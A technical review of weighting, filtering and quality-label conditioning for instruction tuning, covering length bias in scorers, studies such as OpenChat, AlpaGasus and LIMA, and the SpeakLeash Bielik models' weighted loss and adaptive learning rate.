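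A judge's instructions can build in a preference for longer answers. Driss and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash to consider "depth and detail" along with accuracy, relevance and other qualities. Its choices matched the human labels 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement probably reflects inconsistent human votes, and the overall rate doesn't show whether the judge favoured longer answers.

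People also tend to vote for longer answers. In the Arena data, they preferred the shorter answer in only 40% of pairs. This doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may often be more useful, but a scorer trained on such votes could learn to use length as a proxy for quality.

In Li, Yu and colleagues' 2023 experiment, higher self-ratings didn't consistently go to longer text. The web passages averaged 1,722 characters overall, 1,985 among those rated at least 4, and 1,663 among those rated at least 4.5. The generated instructions got shorter as the cut-off rose, averaging 352, 206 and then 115 characters.

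Scores that involve no judge can also be skewed. TracIn, a method that Driss and colleagues tested as an alternative to learned weights, scores examples by estimating their effect on the trusted loss. Among the top 10% of pairs by this score, people had preferred the shorter answer in 81%, twice the usual rate. A reward model trained on that top 10% had a test loss of 1.74, far worse than giving both answers equal odds. With the top 90%, the rate was 42% and the loss was 0.64. The researchers caution that the audit doesn't show that the skew in length caused the high loss.

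A developer can run a similar check before training by comparing the length, source and format of examples with high and low weights. A difference may be legitimate, since good answers to hard questions are often long. The developer can hand-label some short and some long responses to see whether the scorer underrates good short answers or overrates bad long ones.

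## Weighting compared with filtering and with quality labels in the prompt

A developer who has quality scores can use them to weight the loss, to filter out low-scoring examples, or to label examples in the training prompts and then include the good label in the prompt when using the model. Few experiments have compared these options on the same data. In the two that included labels, labels generally worked better than weights. Weighting and filtering performed similarly in an experiment that took its scores from a small trusted dataset.

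### What a quality label changes

With quality conditioning, the model that minimises the loss gives each response its frequency among the training responses with the same label. For a prompt u and a label c,

$$p_\theta(y\mid u,c)=f(y\mid u,c)$$

In the earlier example, where 40% of the responses to a prompt are good, putting the good label in the prompt produces the same share of good responses as filtering. That share is 100% if the labels are perfect and 73% if the scorer misjudges 20% of the good responses and 20% of the bad ones.

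With quality labels in the prompt, the model still trains on the poor responses. A clumsy answer on a rare subject can teach the model about the subject, while the model learns to associate the clumsiness with the bad label. This separation is never complete, because the model uses the same parameters under both labels.

Labels also help when a prompt has only one response and that response is poor. Under a weighted loss, the poor response remains the prompt's only target, however small its weight. With labels, the model is trained to give that response only when the prompt carries the bad label. For the same prompt with the good label, it has to generalize from the labels' effect on other prompts.

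Response-only loss suits this method. The label is part of the prompt, so the model reads it without learning to write it.

### Labels and weights in OpenChat

*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used labels and weights together. The training data came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online. About 6,000 were with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5, and the researchers based each conversation's quality score on which model it was with. As a check, they had GPT-4 rate 128 conversations from each model, and it gave its own higher scores overall.

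The researchers labeled each conversation by writing the name of its source into the markers for the user's and assistant's turns. GPT-4 conversations had a weight of 1 and GPT-3.5 conversations a weight of 0.1. If conversations from both sources are equally long, these weights raise the GPT-4 share of the total weight from 9% to 48%. The researchers trained Llama 2 13B for five passes over the data and always used the GPT-4 label at test time.

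The table gives win rates against older OpenAI models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no labels | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| Weights only | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 64.5 |
| Labels only | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Labels and weights | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |

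(The three scores for training on GPT-4 conversations only average 67.9, so one of the printed figures in that row must be wrong. The ranking is the same either way.)

Labels added 21.3 points with equal weighting and 16.8 points with weighted training. Weights added 7.8 points without labels and 3.3 points with them. Together, labels and weights added 24.6 points. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be added, labels account for about 19 of those points and weights for fewer than 6.

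The small contribution of the weights is expected from the method's derivation. For each label, the target probability of a response is proportional to its frequency times its exponentiated reward, as in reward-weighted regression. But every response with the same label has the same reward, so the reward cancels when the probabilities are normalised. With the labels in the prompt, the weights can only affect how quickly and how closely the model fits each source. The 3.3 points are also uncertain, because Vicuna-bench has 80 questions and its five-point difference amounts to four answers.

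When the researchers gave the finished model the GPT-3.5 label instead, its answers became substantially worse. The model had therefore learned to write differently under the two labels.

Filtering beat weights alone by at least four points, but the comparison covers only one weight, 0.1, for the GPT-3.5 conversations. At that value they still made up about half of the total weight, and 0.01 might have closed the gap. GPT-4 also both wrote the preferred training data and judged the answers, which may have favoured every method that moved the model towards GPT-4's style. Of the fine-tuned models compared on AGIEval, a set of exam questions with known answers, only the one trained with the full method scored above its base model. The comparison of labels, weights and filtering doesn't include that test.

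### Labels, filters and weights in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison, though mainly in pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to prevent three kinds of unwanted output: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the PEP 8 style guide. Web text and public code already contain all three, so the noise was natural. A classifier or a rule-based program scored each sentence or line, and the same scorer later rated the models' output.

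Filtering dropped the low-scoring documents and repeated the rest, which kept the number of training tokens the same. Conditioning put a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence or line. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression used the exponential weights described earlier. The researchers also tested unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of tokens in bad passages. Its success varied widely between tasks.

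Conditioning gave the best overall results. It lowered the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and it was the only method that was Pareto-optimal in all three tasks, meaning that no other method beat it on both output quality and general ability. Filtering ranked first or second at avoiding unwanted text, but it reduced general ability the most on two tasks. The weighted losses significantly lowered general ability and reduced unwanted text only slightly.

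The weights were very mild, so this is weaker evidence against weighting than it seems. In the toxicity task, the reward was minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, and the temperature for reward-weighted regression was 1, so even the most toxic sentence had a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37. In the personal-information task, the reward was minus the number of items found per character, and the temperature was 10. A 50-character sentence containing one telephone number would have a weight of exp(−0.02/10), or 0.998, which is practically the same as no weighting. Korbak and colleagues chose these temperatures after a search, so stronger weights may have done worse by their criteria. Still, the result provides little evidence about weights of 1 and 0.1.

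Batch size may also have contributed to the loss of general ability. In the toxicity task, the search selected batches of 1,024 for the weighted losses and 64 for the other methods. With a fixed amount of data, the larger batches allow a sixteenth as many updates. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with known answers, after further training on each task.

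| Pretraining loss | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditioning | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Among the personal-information models, which all used batches of 64, the weighted losses did little or no harm. On HumanEval, which runs generated code against test cases, filtering and both weighted losses matched or outperformed conditioning.

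Korbak and colleagues also tested the methods in what they call fine-tuning. They took models that had completed half or nine-tenths of ordinary pretraining and switched to each of the other losses for the rest, still training on web documents and code rather than prompts and responses. Conditioning on labels also worked well in this setting, but less well than using labels from the start. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth.

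Adding new label tokens to an already trained model made it temporarily worse, visibly so for the first 100 million tokens. This would matter more in instruction tuning, where many datasets are much smaller than that. *OpenChat* wrote its labels in ordinary text, which the base model could already process.

### Small filtered sets, then and at scale

Filtering became popular in 2023, when two studies found that models trained on fewer than 10,000 examples made better assistants than models trained on the 52,000 in Alpaca. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on all the data, the filtered set, and a random set of the same size as the filtered one.

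GPT-4 rated the answers of models trained on the filtered data above those of both alternatives on four test sets. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on filtered data won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33. A looser threshold of 4.0, which kept 39,000 examples, produced a model about as good as one trained on all the examples.

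Filtering did less well on benchmarks with known answers. The 7B model scored 40.9 on MMLU with all the data, 38.8 with the filtered set and 36.9 with the random set, so choosing better examples recovered slightly less than half of the score lost by training on less data. On the other three benchmarks, the filtered and full models differed by less than a point. The filter also removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is why the model showed no advantage at coding. Giving the removed examples a weight above zero would have kept some of that coding training.

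In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. In comparisons on 300 prompts, people rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to prefer its answers to those of a model trained on Alpaca. The researchers wrote a fifth of the examples themselves and took most of the rest from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, rather than filtering one dataset, so the comparison with Alpaca changes the source of the data as well as its size.

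A smaller test in the same paper is closer to a filtering experiment. Zhou and colleagues trained one 7B model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the first model's responses half a point higher on a scale of 1 to 6. The filters required at least ten votes, a length of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and no use of the first person, so some of the improvement may reflect length and style.

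These successes haven't carried over reliably to larger datasets. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly tested selection methods on pools far smaller than those used in practice. Many methods did worse than random selection on pools of millions of examples. One exception was RDS, which selects examples whose representations in a language model resemble those of target-task examples. It beat random selection even when both used the same amount of computation. However, RDS selects for relevance, so its success doesn't show that removing wrong answers helps at this scale.

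Some newer work still tests at the scale of earlier studies. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) selects 5% to 15% of two versions of Alpaca and uses a language model to compare the results with those of training on all 52,000 examples.

Small sets may also look better immediately after fine-tuning than they do later. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that training on fewer examples for more passes, or with a higher learning rate, improved mathematics scores. Accuracy on MATH-500 was up to 8.75% higher than with data that didn't repeat. However, a high score after fine-tuning didn't reliably predict a high score after reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should compare datasets after that stage.

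*TailSFT* (2026) filters during training without a quality score. It records each example's loss under the base model, then drops the fraction of examples whose loss has fallen furthest. This fraction can start at zero and increase, so that training uses every example early and mostly unlearned ones late. The method improved on ordinary fine-tuning of OLMo-3 7B for code and mathematics. It could backfire on noisy data, because wrong answers that the model is slow to learn would stay in training the longest.

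### Scoring examples by in-context learning

*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared weighting with filtering, using the same scores for both. Each score is an estimate of how much a training example would reduce the model's loss on a small trusted dataset, called the holdout set.

Let z be a training response and h the responses in the holdout set, with all prompts given. Bayes' rule gives

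$$-\log p(h\mid z)=-\log p(h)-\bigl[\log p(z\mid h)-\log p(z)\bigr]$$

The left side is the loss on the holdout set after learning from z. The first term on the right is the same for every training example, so the most useful example is the one whose own probability rises most once the model has learned from the holdout set. An earlier method, RHO-Loss, measures this rise by training a second model on the holdout set. Zhang and colleagues instead put a few holdout examples into the prompt and rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples without any change to its parameters. The score is

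$$s(x,y)=\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,\text{holdout examples})$$

Suppose three training responses each have a loss of 40 without the holdout examples and losses of 32, 39 and 45 with them. Their scores are 8, 1 and −5. The method rescales the scores within each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which gives weights of 1, 0.46 and 0. Because the weights are relative to the batch, the lowest-scoring example gets no weight and the highest gets full weight, even if all the examples are good or all are bad.

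By default, the method uses the three holdout examples most similar to each training example and scores the data once, before training. In one experiment this added about 1.5% to the training time, compared with 10% for RHO-Loss.

#### A test with planted errors

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They set aside 1,000 training problems as the holdout set and corrupted 40% of the rest by removing reasoning steps, shuffling them or having a weaker model rewrite them. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model answered correctly.

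| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Original data, equal weights | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Corrupted data, equal weights | 52.8 | 62.4 |
| Corrupted data, weighted | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| Corrupted data, best half of each batch | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Corrupted data, best 5% overall | 78.9 | 80.8 |

With equal weights, fine-tuning on the corrupted data made both models much worse than before. Weighting brought them within two points of models trained on the original data. Most of that recovery was damage that a developer could also have avoided by not fine-tuning. Compared with the untuned models, weighting gave Llama 70% of the improvement it got from the original data, and Qwen 92%.

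Weighting and filtering performed almost equally on Llama, where keeping the best half of each batch gave about three more correct answers out of 1,319 than weighting. On Qwen, weighting gave about 34 more. Each figure is a single score, so the Qwen result is only moderate evidence for weighting. The study also lacks a control model trained on only the 60% of solutions that were intact, so it is unclear whether the weighted model learned anything from the corrupted solutions or ignored them.

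Planted errors are probably easier to detect than natural ones. The trusted solutions in the prompt do little to make a solution with missing or shuffled steps more predictable, because it looks different from them. A tidy solution with one arithmetic mistake would look much like a correct one.

#### Tests with natural noise

Zhang and colleagues also used the method on general instruction data, with holdout examples from the cleaned version of Alpaca. They had GPT-4o compare the weighted models with models trained with equal weights, and told it to choose the answer closer to a reference in content, length and style, even if the other answer was better. GPT-4o chose the weighted models in 71% to 83% of comparisons, so these win rates measure resemblance to the trusted data.

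Another experiment, on questions from Yahoo Answers, shows the difference. The target topic was sports, where users' answers tend to be short. When asked which sports favour small people, the untuned model named seven and explained why size can help, while the weighted model replied only "Polo."

On the same dataset, the researchers compared weighting with keeping only the top half, quarter or tenth of examples by score. The filtered models won 41%, 49% and 40% of comparisons against the weighted one. With the best threshold, filtering was therefore about as good as weighting, but weighting didn't require finding that threshold.

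A wrong answer can also score higher than a correct one. In one of the paper's examples, two responses list types of facial recognition. The response that correctly describes two-dimensional, three-dimensional and thermal systems scored 5.56, while the one that wrongly includes fingerprints and iris scans scored 15.40.

### Other comparisons since 2025

Driss and colleagues also compared their learned weights with filtering, again training reward models on the Arena data and testing them on science, mathematics and coding. The test loss was 0.578 with learned weights, 15% lower than with equal weights, and 0.619 with the best of three filtering methods. The noise was natural, and the test labels came from qualified people or automatic checks of the answers, not from a language-model judge. However, the filtering methods used different scores, so better scores may explain the result as well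 as weighting does.

Weighting can also follow filtering. Wu and colleagues tested Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted fine-tuning on mathematics solutions that had already passed a check. This method multiplies the loss by the ratio of the current model's probability for the training text to a reference model's. It raised the average score over five benchmarks from 30.3 with equal weights to 31.9. The ratio doesn't measure quality, but the result suggests that weights can help a little even when the data contains few wrong answers.

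*Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026) both filters and weights the examples in every batch. The method looks for a few examples whose combined gradient matches the gradient on a small target dataset. Suppose the target gradient is (1.2, 1), two near-duplicate training examples both have the gradient (1, 0), and a third has (0, 1). Scoring each example separately would select both duplicates, because they align best with the target. The method instead selects one duplicate and subtracts its gradient from the target, leaving (0.2, 1), which the third example matches best. A second step sets the weights of the two selected examples to 1.2 and 1, which reproduces the target gradient exactly.

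No fixed quality score accounts for how an example's value depends on what else is in the batch. In Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues' experiments, scoring each example separately reached about the same peak performance as their method but got worse later in training. Allowing negative weights made training diverge. Their method outperformed earlier ways of selecting data during training with the same data budget, though it is designed more for relevance to a target task than for correctness.

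### Comparisons still missing

No published experiment seems to have compared equal weights, graded weights, filtering and labels by training a current model on the same naturally noisy instruction data, with the same quality scores, and checking the results against known answers. *OpenChat* has the closest design, but it used a 2023 model and GPT-4 judged the answers. The GSM8K test used newer models and had reliable answers, but its errors were added deliberately and it didn't include labels. Ociepa and colleagues used quality weights on real instruction data in 2025, before the Bielik project switched to cleaned data.

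Such an experiment would also have to test weights of different sizes, because a result at 0.5 can't be assumed to hold at 0.01. *OpenChat* tried only 0.1 for its weaker source, and the weights in Korbak and colleagues' study were often close to 1.

The amount of training also needs to be equal. Chen and colleagues made the same number of passes over every dataset, so their filtered model had fewer than a fifth as many updates as the model trained on all the data. Korbak and colleagues repeated the filtered data to keep the number of training tokens equal, which increases the risk of memorisation. Training on the filtered data both ways would separate the effect of cleaner data from the effect of shorter training.

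Quality labels in the prompt need to be tested with scores for individual examples. *OpenChat* labelled whole sources, and its two sources differed in style as well as quality, so the model had an easy pattern to learn. If a language model labelled each response and misjudged a fifth of them, the labels might separate good answers from bad ones much less cleanly.

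## Both methods in one training run: the Bielik models

SpeakLeash, a Polish open-science project, develops the Bielik language models with the supercomputing centre Cyfronet. Its early models used response-only loss and quality-weighted loss together, on millions of examples of uneven quality. The team published the example weights and the rule for assigning them, so readers can estimate how the weighting changed the mixture of training data. The accounts of this training include no comparison with equal weights, so it is unknown how much the weighting improved the models.

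### The 2024 recipe

Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2024) describe the first model in *Bielik 7B v0.1*. They continued pretraining Mistral 7B on 36 billion tokens, mostly Polish, and then fine-tuned it for three passes over more than 2.3 million instructions. No open set of Polish instructions was large enough, so they combined several kinds of data. Annotators wrote some examples, and a language model generated others from a million articles in the pretraining data. Two English collections, OpenHermes-2.5 and orca-math-word-problems-200k, made up half of the total.

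The team masked the users' instructions and the template's control tokens, then multiplied each response's loss by an example weight. They call this Weighted Instruction Cross-Entropy Loss. For a prompt u and a response y, it is

$$L_i=-w_i\sum_t\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid u_i,y_{i,<t})$$

The weight depends on where the example came from and, for generated examples, on whether a person had checked it.

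| Weight | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Written by annotators, or from either English collection |
| 0.7 | Generated from articles, then checked and corrected by a person |
| 0.5 | Generated from articles and not checked |

In the journal version of *Bielik 7B v0.1*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for keeping the unchecked examples. The examples add volume and variety, their lower weight limits their influence, and many have a sound task structure and partly useful content that filtering would waste. The journal version adds that such weighting "has been shown to improve model robustness and generalization", citing *LIMA* and *AlpaGasus*. But those studies compared small, selected datasets with larger ones and did not test example weights.

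The journal version also describes a check that could have produced finer weights. Mixtral 8x22B wrote the generated pairs, a language-model judge evaluated them at scale, and people spot-checked about 1,000 to validate the judge. The weighting rule doesn't use the judge's scores, so unchecked pairs have a weight of 0.5 whether they are excellent or poor. Everything in the English collections has a weight of 1.0. The tiers therefore reflect trust in a source more than the quality of each response.

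The Bielik team credits the idea partly to C-RLFT, the method used to train *OpenChat*. Most of *OpenChat*'s gain came from source labels, but the Bielik recipe describes only weights.

The Bielik team cites Shi and colleagues to support masking. That study left template tokens out of the loss but argued for training on the user's instructions when responses are short or examples are few, so it supports only part of the team's approach. Masking was still a reasonable choice because the Bielik dataset is large, although tasks such as answering questions about an article often combine a long prompt with a short response.

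### The adaptive learning rate

The third part of the recipe changes the learning rate from batch to batch. If η is the scheduled rate, T the number of tokens in the batch and B a fixed reference size, the rate becomes

$$\eta_{\text{adaptive}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{T}{B}}$$

A batch with four times as many tokens therefore has twice the learning rate. The team wanted instructions of different lengths to have a consistent influence, and took the idea from earlier work on how learning rates should vary with batch size.

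If the software averages the loss over tokens, each token in the larger batch has a quarter of the usual share of the gradient. Doubling the learning rate raises each token's influence to about half the usual level. AdamW would cancel a constant factor on the loss, but it doesn't cancel this doubling because it applies the learning rate after normalising the gradient.

However, the formula cannot balance examples within a batch, because they all share one learning rate. It can correct for differences between batches, but these were probably small. Training covered 2.1 billion tokens in 55,440 steps of 128 examples, or about 38,000 tokens per step and 300 per example. If the standard deviation of example length was also about 300, the total length of a batch would typically vary by 9% and the learning rate by only 4%.

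Training for the next model, Bielik 11B v2, packed several examples into each row of up to 8,192 tokens. Packing makes the total number of tokens nearly constant, but the number of response tokens can still vary. The descriptions of the formula don't make clear whether T is the total number of tokens or only the number of response tokens.

This ambiguity matters when comparing masked and unmasked training. Suppose T counts only the tokens included in the loss, and prompts are as long as responses. Removing the mask would then double T and raise the learning rate by 41%, so any change in performance could come from the higher learning rate instead of the prompt loss. Example weights don't affect the learning rate this way because T doesn't include them.

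### How the weights favour English

All the English examples have a weight of 1.0, while most of the Polish ones probably have 0.5. If the entire other half of the data had a weight of 0.5, the English share of the total weight would be

$$\frac{0.5\times1.0}{0.5\times1.0+0.5\times0.5}=67\%$$

The weights would thus raise the English share from 50% to 67%, before counting length, in a model intended for Polish.

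The true English share is probably a little lower because some Polish examples were written by hand. If the model generated one pair from each of the million articles, about 150,000 Polish examples remain. If those have a weight of 1.0 and the generated pairs have a weight of 0.5, the English share is 64%.

Length complicates this further, because Bielik 7B kept Mistral's tokeniser, which splits Polish words into more pieces than English ones. The preamble to Poland's constitution takes 747 tokens in Polish and 408 in English translation. If the Polish and English halves of the data contained equivalent text at this ratio, English would have 35% of the response tokens. Weights of 1.0 for English and 0.5 for Polish would raise its share of the total weight to 52% with token averaging, and to 67% again with averaging by example.

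The weights also change the mixture of tasks. The English mathematics collection has about 200,000 problems, or 9% of the dataset. If every example outside the English half had a weight of 0.5, the collection's weighted share would rise to 12%, ignoring differences in example length. The summaries, emails and questions generated from Polish articles would have a smaller share.

Ociepa and colleagues show this kind of change in their 2025 report on Bielik 11B v2, which charts the instruction categories before and after applying the example weights. Comparing the charts shows which categories gained or lost influence. However, the charts might not show a shift between languages if each category contains both Polish and English examples.

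The first model's results give a reason to check the language mixture. On a Polish version of MT-Bench, only 89% of Bielik 7B's responses were in Polish, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo answered entirely in Polish. Adjusting for the language of its answers lowered Bielik's average score from 6.08 to 5.40. The extra weight on English may have contributed, but so may the large number of English examples or the English in its pretraining. Training the same model with equal weights would help separate these causes.

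### Why the scores don't isolate the weights

The 2024 paper contains no such run, and the 11B v2 report doesn't describe one in its account of fine-tuning, so their benchmark scores can't be credited to the quality weights.

The first paper's abstract reports a gain of nine percentage points over Mistral 7B on RAG Reader, a test of answering questions from supplied text. In the results table, the gain of nearly nine points is in the average over all tasks, where the fine-tuned Bielik scored 39.28 and the untuned Mistral 30.67. On RAG Reader itself, they scored 86.00 and 85.39. The comparison combines the effects of masking and the weights with those of extra pretraining, new instruction data and the adaptive rate.

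Bielik's average leaderboard score rose from 29.38 before fine-tuning to 39.28 after. This comparison removes the effect of pretraining, but the gain still reflects everything the team did during fine-tuning. The leaderboard also tested instruction-tuned models without their chat templates, which the team says may have skewed the results.

The weights may even have had little effect. Training used one example per device, and the 2024 paper doesn't state the loss's denominator. If each device divided its loss by its own sum of weights, the weights would have cancelled out. The 11B v2 report says weighting "increases training robustness and efficiency", but its description of the method gives no measurements of either.

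### From example weights to cleaner data

The project kept using the weighted loss as its instruction dataset grew from 16 million instructions for *Bielik 11B v2.0 Instruct* to 20 million for *Bielik 11B v2.3 Instruct*, according to their model cards. Both cards attribute worse performance to the uneven quality of the instructions and present the weighted loss, adaptive learning rate and masking as remedies.

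Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Bielik v3 Small* for models with 1.5 and 4.5 billion parameters. They removed low-quality and faulty examples from the 11B v2 dataset, regenerated some of the others, and used Bielik 11B v2.3 to write new ones. The resulting set had 19 million instructions. The report lists masking and the adaptive learning rate but no longer mentions example weights.

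| Model | Date | Instructions | Adaptive rate | Example weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B v0.1 | 2024 | 2.3 million | Listed | Listed |
| 11B v2 | May 2025 | 20 million | Listed | Listed |
| v3 Small | May 2025 | 19 million, cleaned | Listed | Not listed |
| 11B v2.6 | June 2025 | 20 million | Listed | Listed |
| 11B v3 | January 2026 | 20 million | Not listed | Not listed |

The change didn't apply to every model at once. SpeakLeash released *Bielik 11B v2.6 Instruct* after the v3 Small report, and its model card still lists the weighted loss.

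For 11B v3, Ociepa and colleagues list response-only masking and a constant learning rate, but don't mention example weights or the adaptive formula. They say the constant rate keeps optimisation stable. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling Through Tokenizer Optimization* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026), a later report on versions with a Polish tokeniser, describes using the same post-training pipeline and "curated" high-quality pairs. It doesn't mention weights either.

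The team probably dropped the quality weights, but the technical reports don't mention dropping them or give a reason. Their absence from these reports is stronger evidence than their absence from the model cards, because the reports describe fine-tuning in detail and earlier ones had presented weighting as a key innovation. The model cards also omit methods that the reports describe. SpeakLeash's model card for *Bielik 4.5B v3.0 Instruct* leaves out masking and the adaptive learning rate, and its card for *Bielik 11B v3.0 Instruct* leaves out masking.

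Cleaning the data would have reduced the need for weighting. When a prompt appears only once, regenerating a poor response replaces the training target, which weighting cannot do. However, the new response can still be wrong, and a model trained on its predecessor's responses can learn the predecessor's errors.

Scores from successive versions can't show whether cleaning worked better than weighting. On a Polish test of emotional understanding, 11B v2.6 scored 73.8 and 11B v3 scored 71.2. The newer model also differed in pretraining, learning-rate schedule and preference data, so its lower score is not evidence that removing the weights did harm.

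### When a prompt and its response differ in quality

The Bielik weight is supposed to represent the quality of a whole instruction-response pair. But a clear question can have a wrong answer, and a badly written question can have an excellent one. A more flexible loss has separate weights for the two parts, a for the prompt and b for the response:

$$L=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\left[a_i\sum_{t\in u_i}\ell_{i,t}+b_i\sum_{t\in y_i}\ell_{i,t}\right]$$

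Here ℓ is the loss on one token. Response-only loss with a quality weight w sets a to 0 and b to w. If the developer adds a prompt loss weight λ but keeps one quality weight for the whole example, a becomes λw and b remains w. Lowering w because the response is wrong then also reduces training on the prompt, even if the prompt is good.

Suppose a clear 100-token prompt has a wrong 20-token response, λ is 0.1 and the developer wants to halve the response's weight.

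| Loss | Total weight on the prompt | Total weight on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Response-only, response weight 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Prompt loss, example weight 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Prompt loss, response weight 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

The last option keeps the full training signal from the prompt. Whether learning to predict prompts helps the model depends on the data and the task.

Different faults call for different pairs of weights. The choices below assume that the developer wants some loss on good prompts.

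| Prompt | Response | Weight on prompt | Weight on response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Correct | λ | 1 |
| Clear | Wrong | λ | Low or 0 |
| Misspelled but understandable | Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Missing the article it refers to | Invented summary | 0 | Low or 0 |
| Clear | Good answer to another question | λ | 0 |

A single score for the pair can't distinguish a clear question with a wrong answer from a misspelled question with a correct one, though the two pairs need opposite treatment. The response's score also has to depend on the prompt, because the invented summary and the misplaced answer may look fine on their own.

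Masking the prompt simplifies the problem, since only the response needs a weight, but it doesn't make a pair-level score suitable for weighting the response. If a rater marks down a pair for a clumsy instruction, response-only training gives less weight to a response that may be excellent. This could waste useful data, since real users also write clumsy instructions, and Alajrami and colleagues found little harm from training on damaged instructions with intact responses.

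Some methods weight both tokens and examples. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) multiplies each token's loss by one weight and each example's loss by another. Both weights come from the model's confidence, so they don't measure prompt quality and response quality separately. The paper also notes that the average example weight can vary between batches, which changes the scale of the gradient.

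The experiments on prompt loss described earlier changed token weights while treating all examples equally. *OpenChat*'s comparison changed example weights and labels but not the amount of prompt loss. To measure how the two choices interact, a developer could train four models on the same noisy data:

| | Equal example weights | Quality weights |
|---|---|---|
| Response-only loss | A | B |
| Some loss on the prompt | C | D |

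If A, B, C and D are the models' scores, the interaction is (D − C) − (B − A). A positive value would mean that quality weights help more when the loss includes the prompt. This might happen if poor examples usually have poor prompts too, since the weights would reduce the effect of errors in both parts. A negative value would be more likely if most poor responses follow good prompts, because the weights would also reduce what the model learns from those prompts. Training a fifth model with separate weights for prompts and responses would test whether preserving the weight of good prompts removes this disadvantage.
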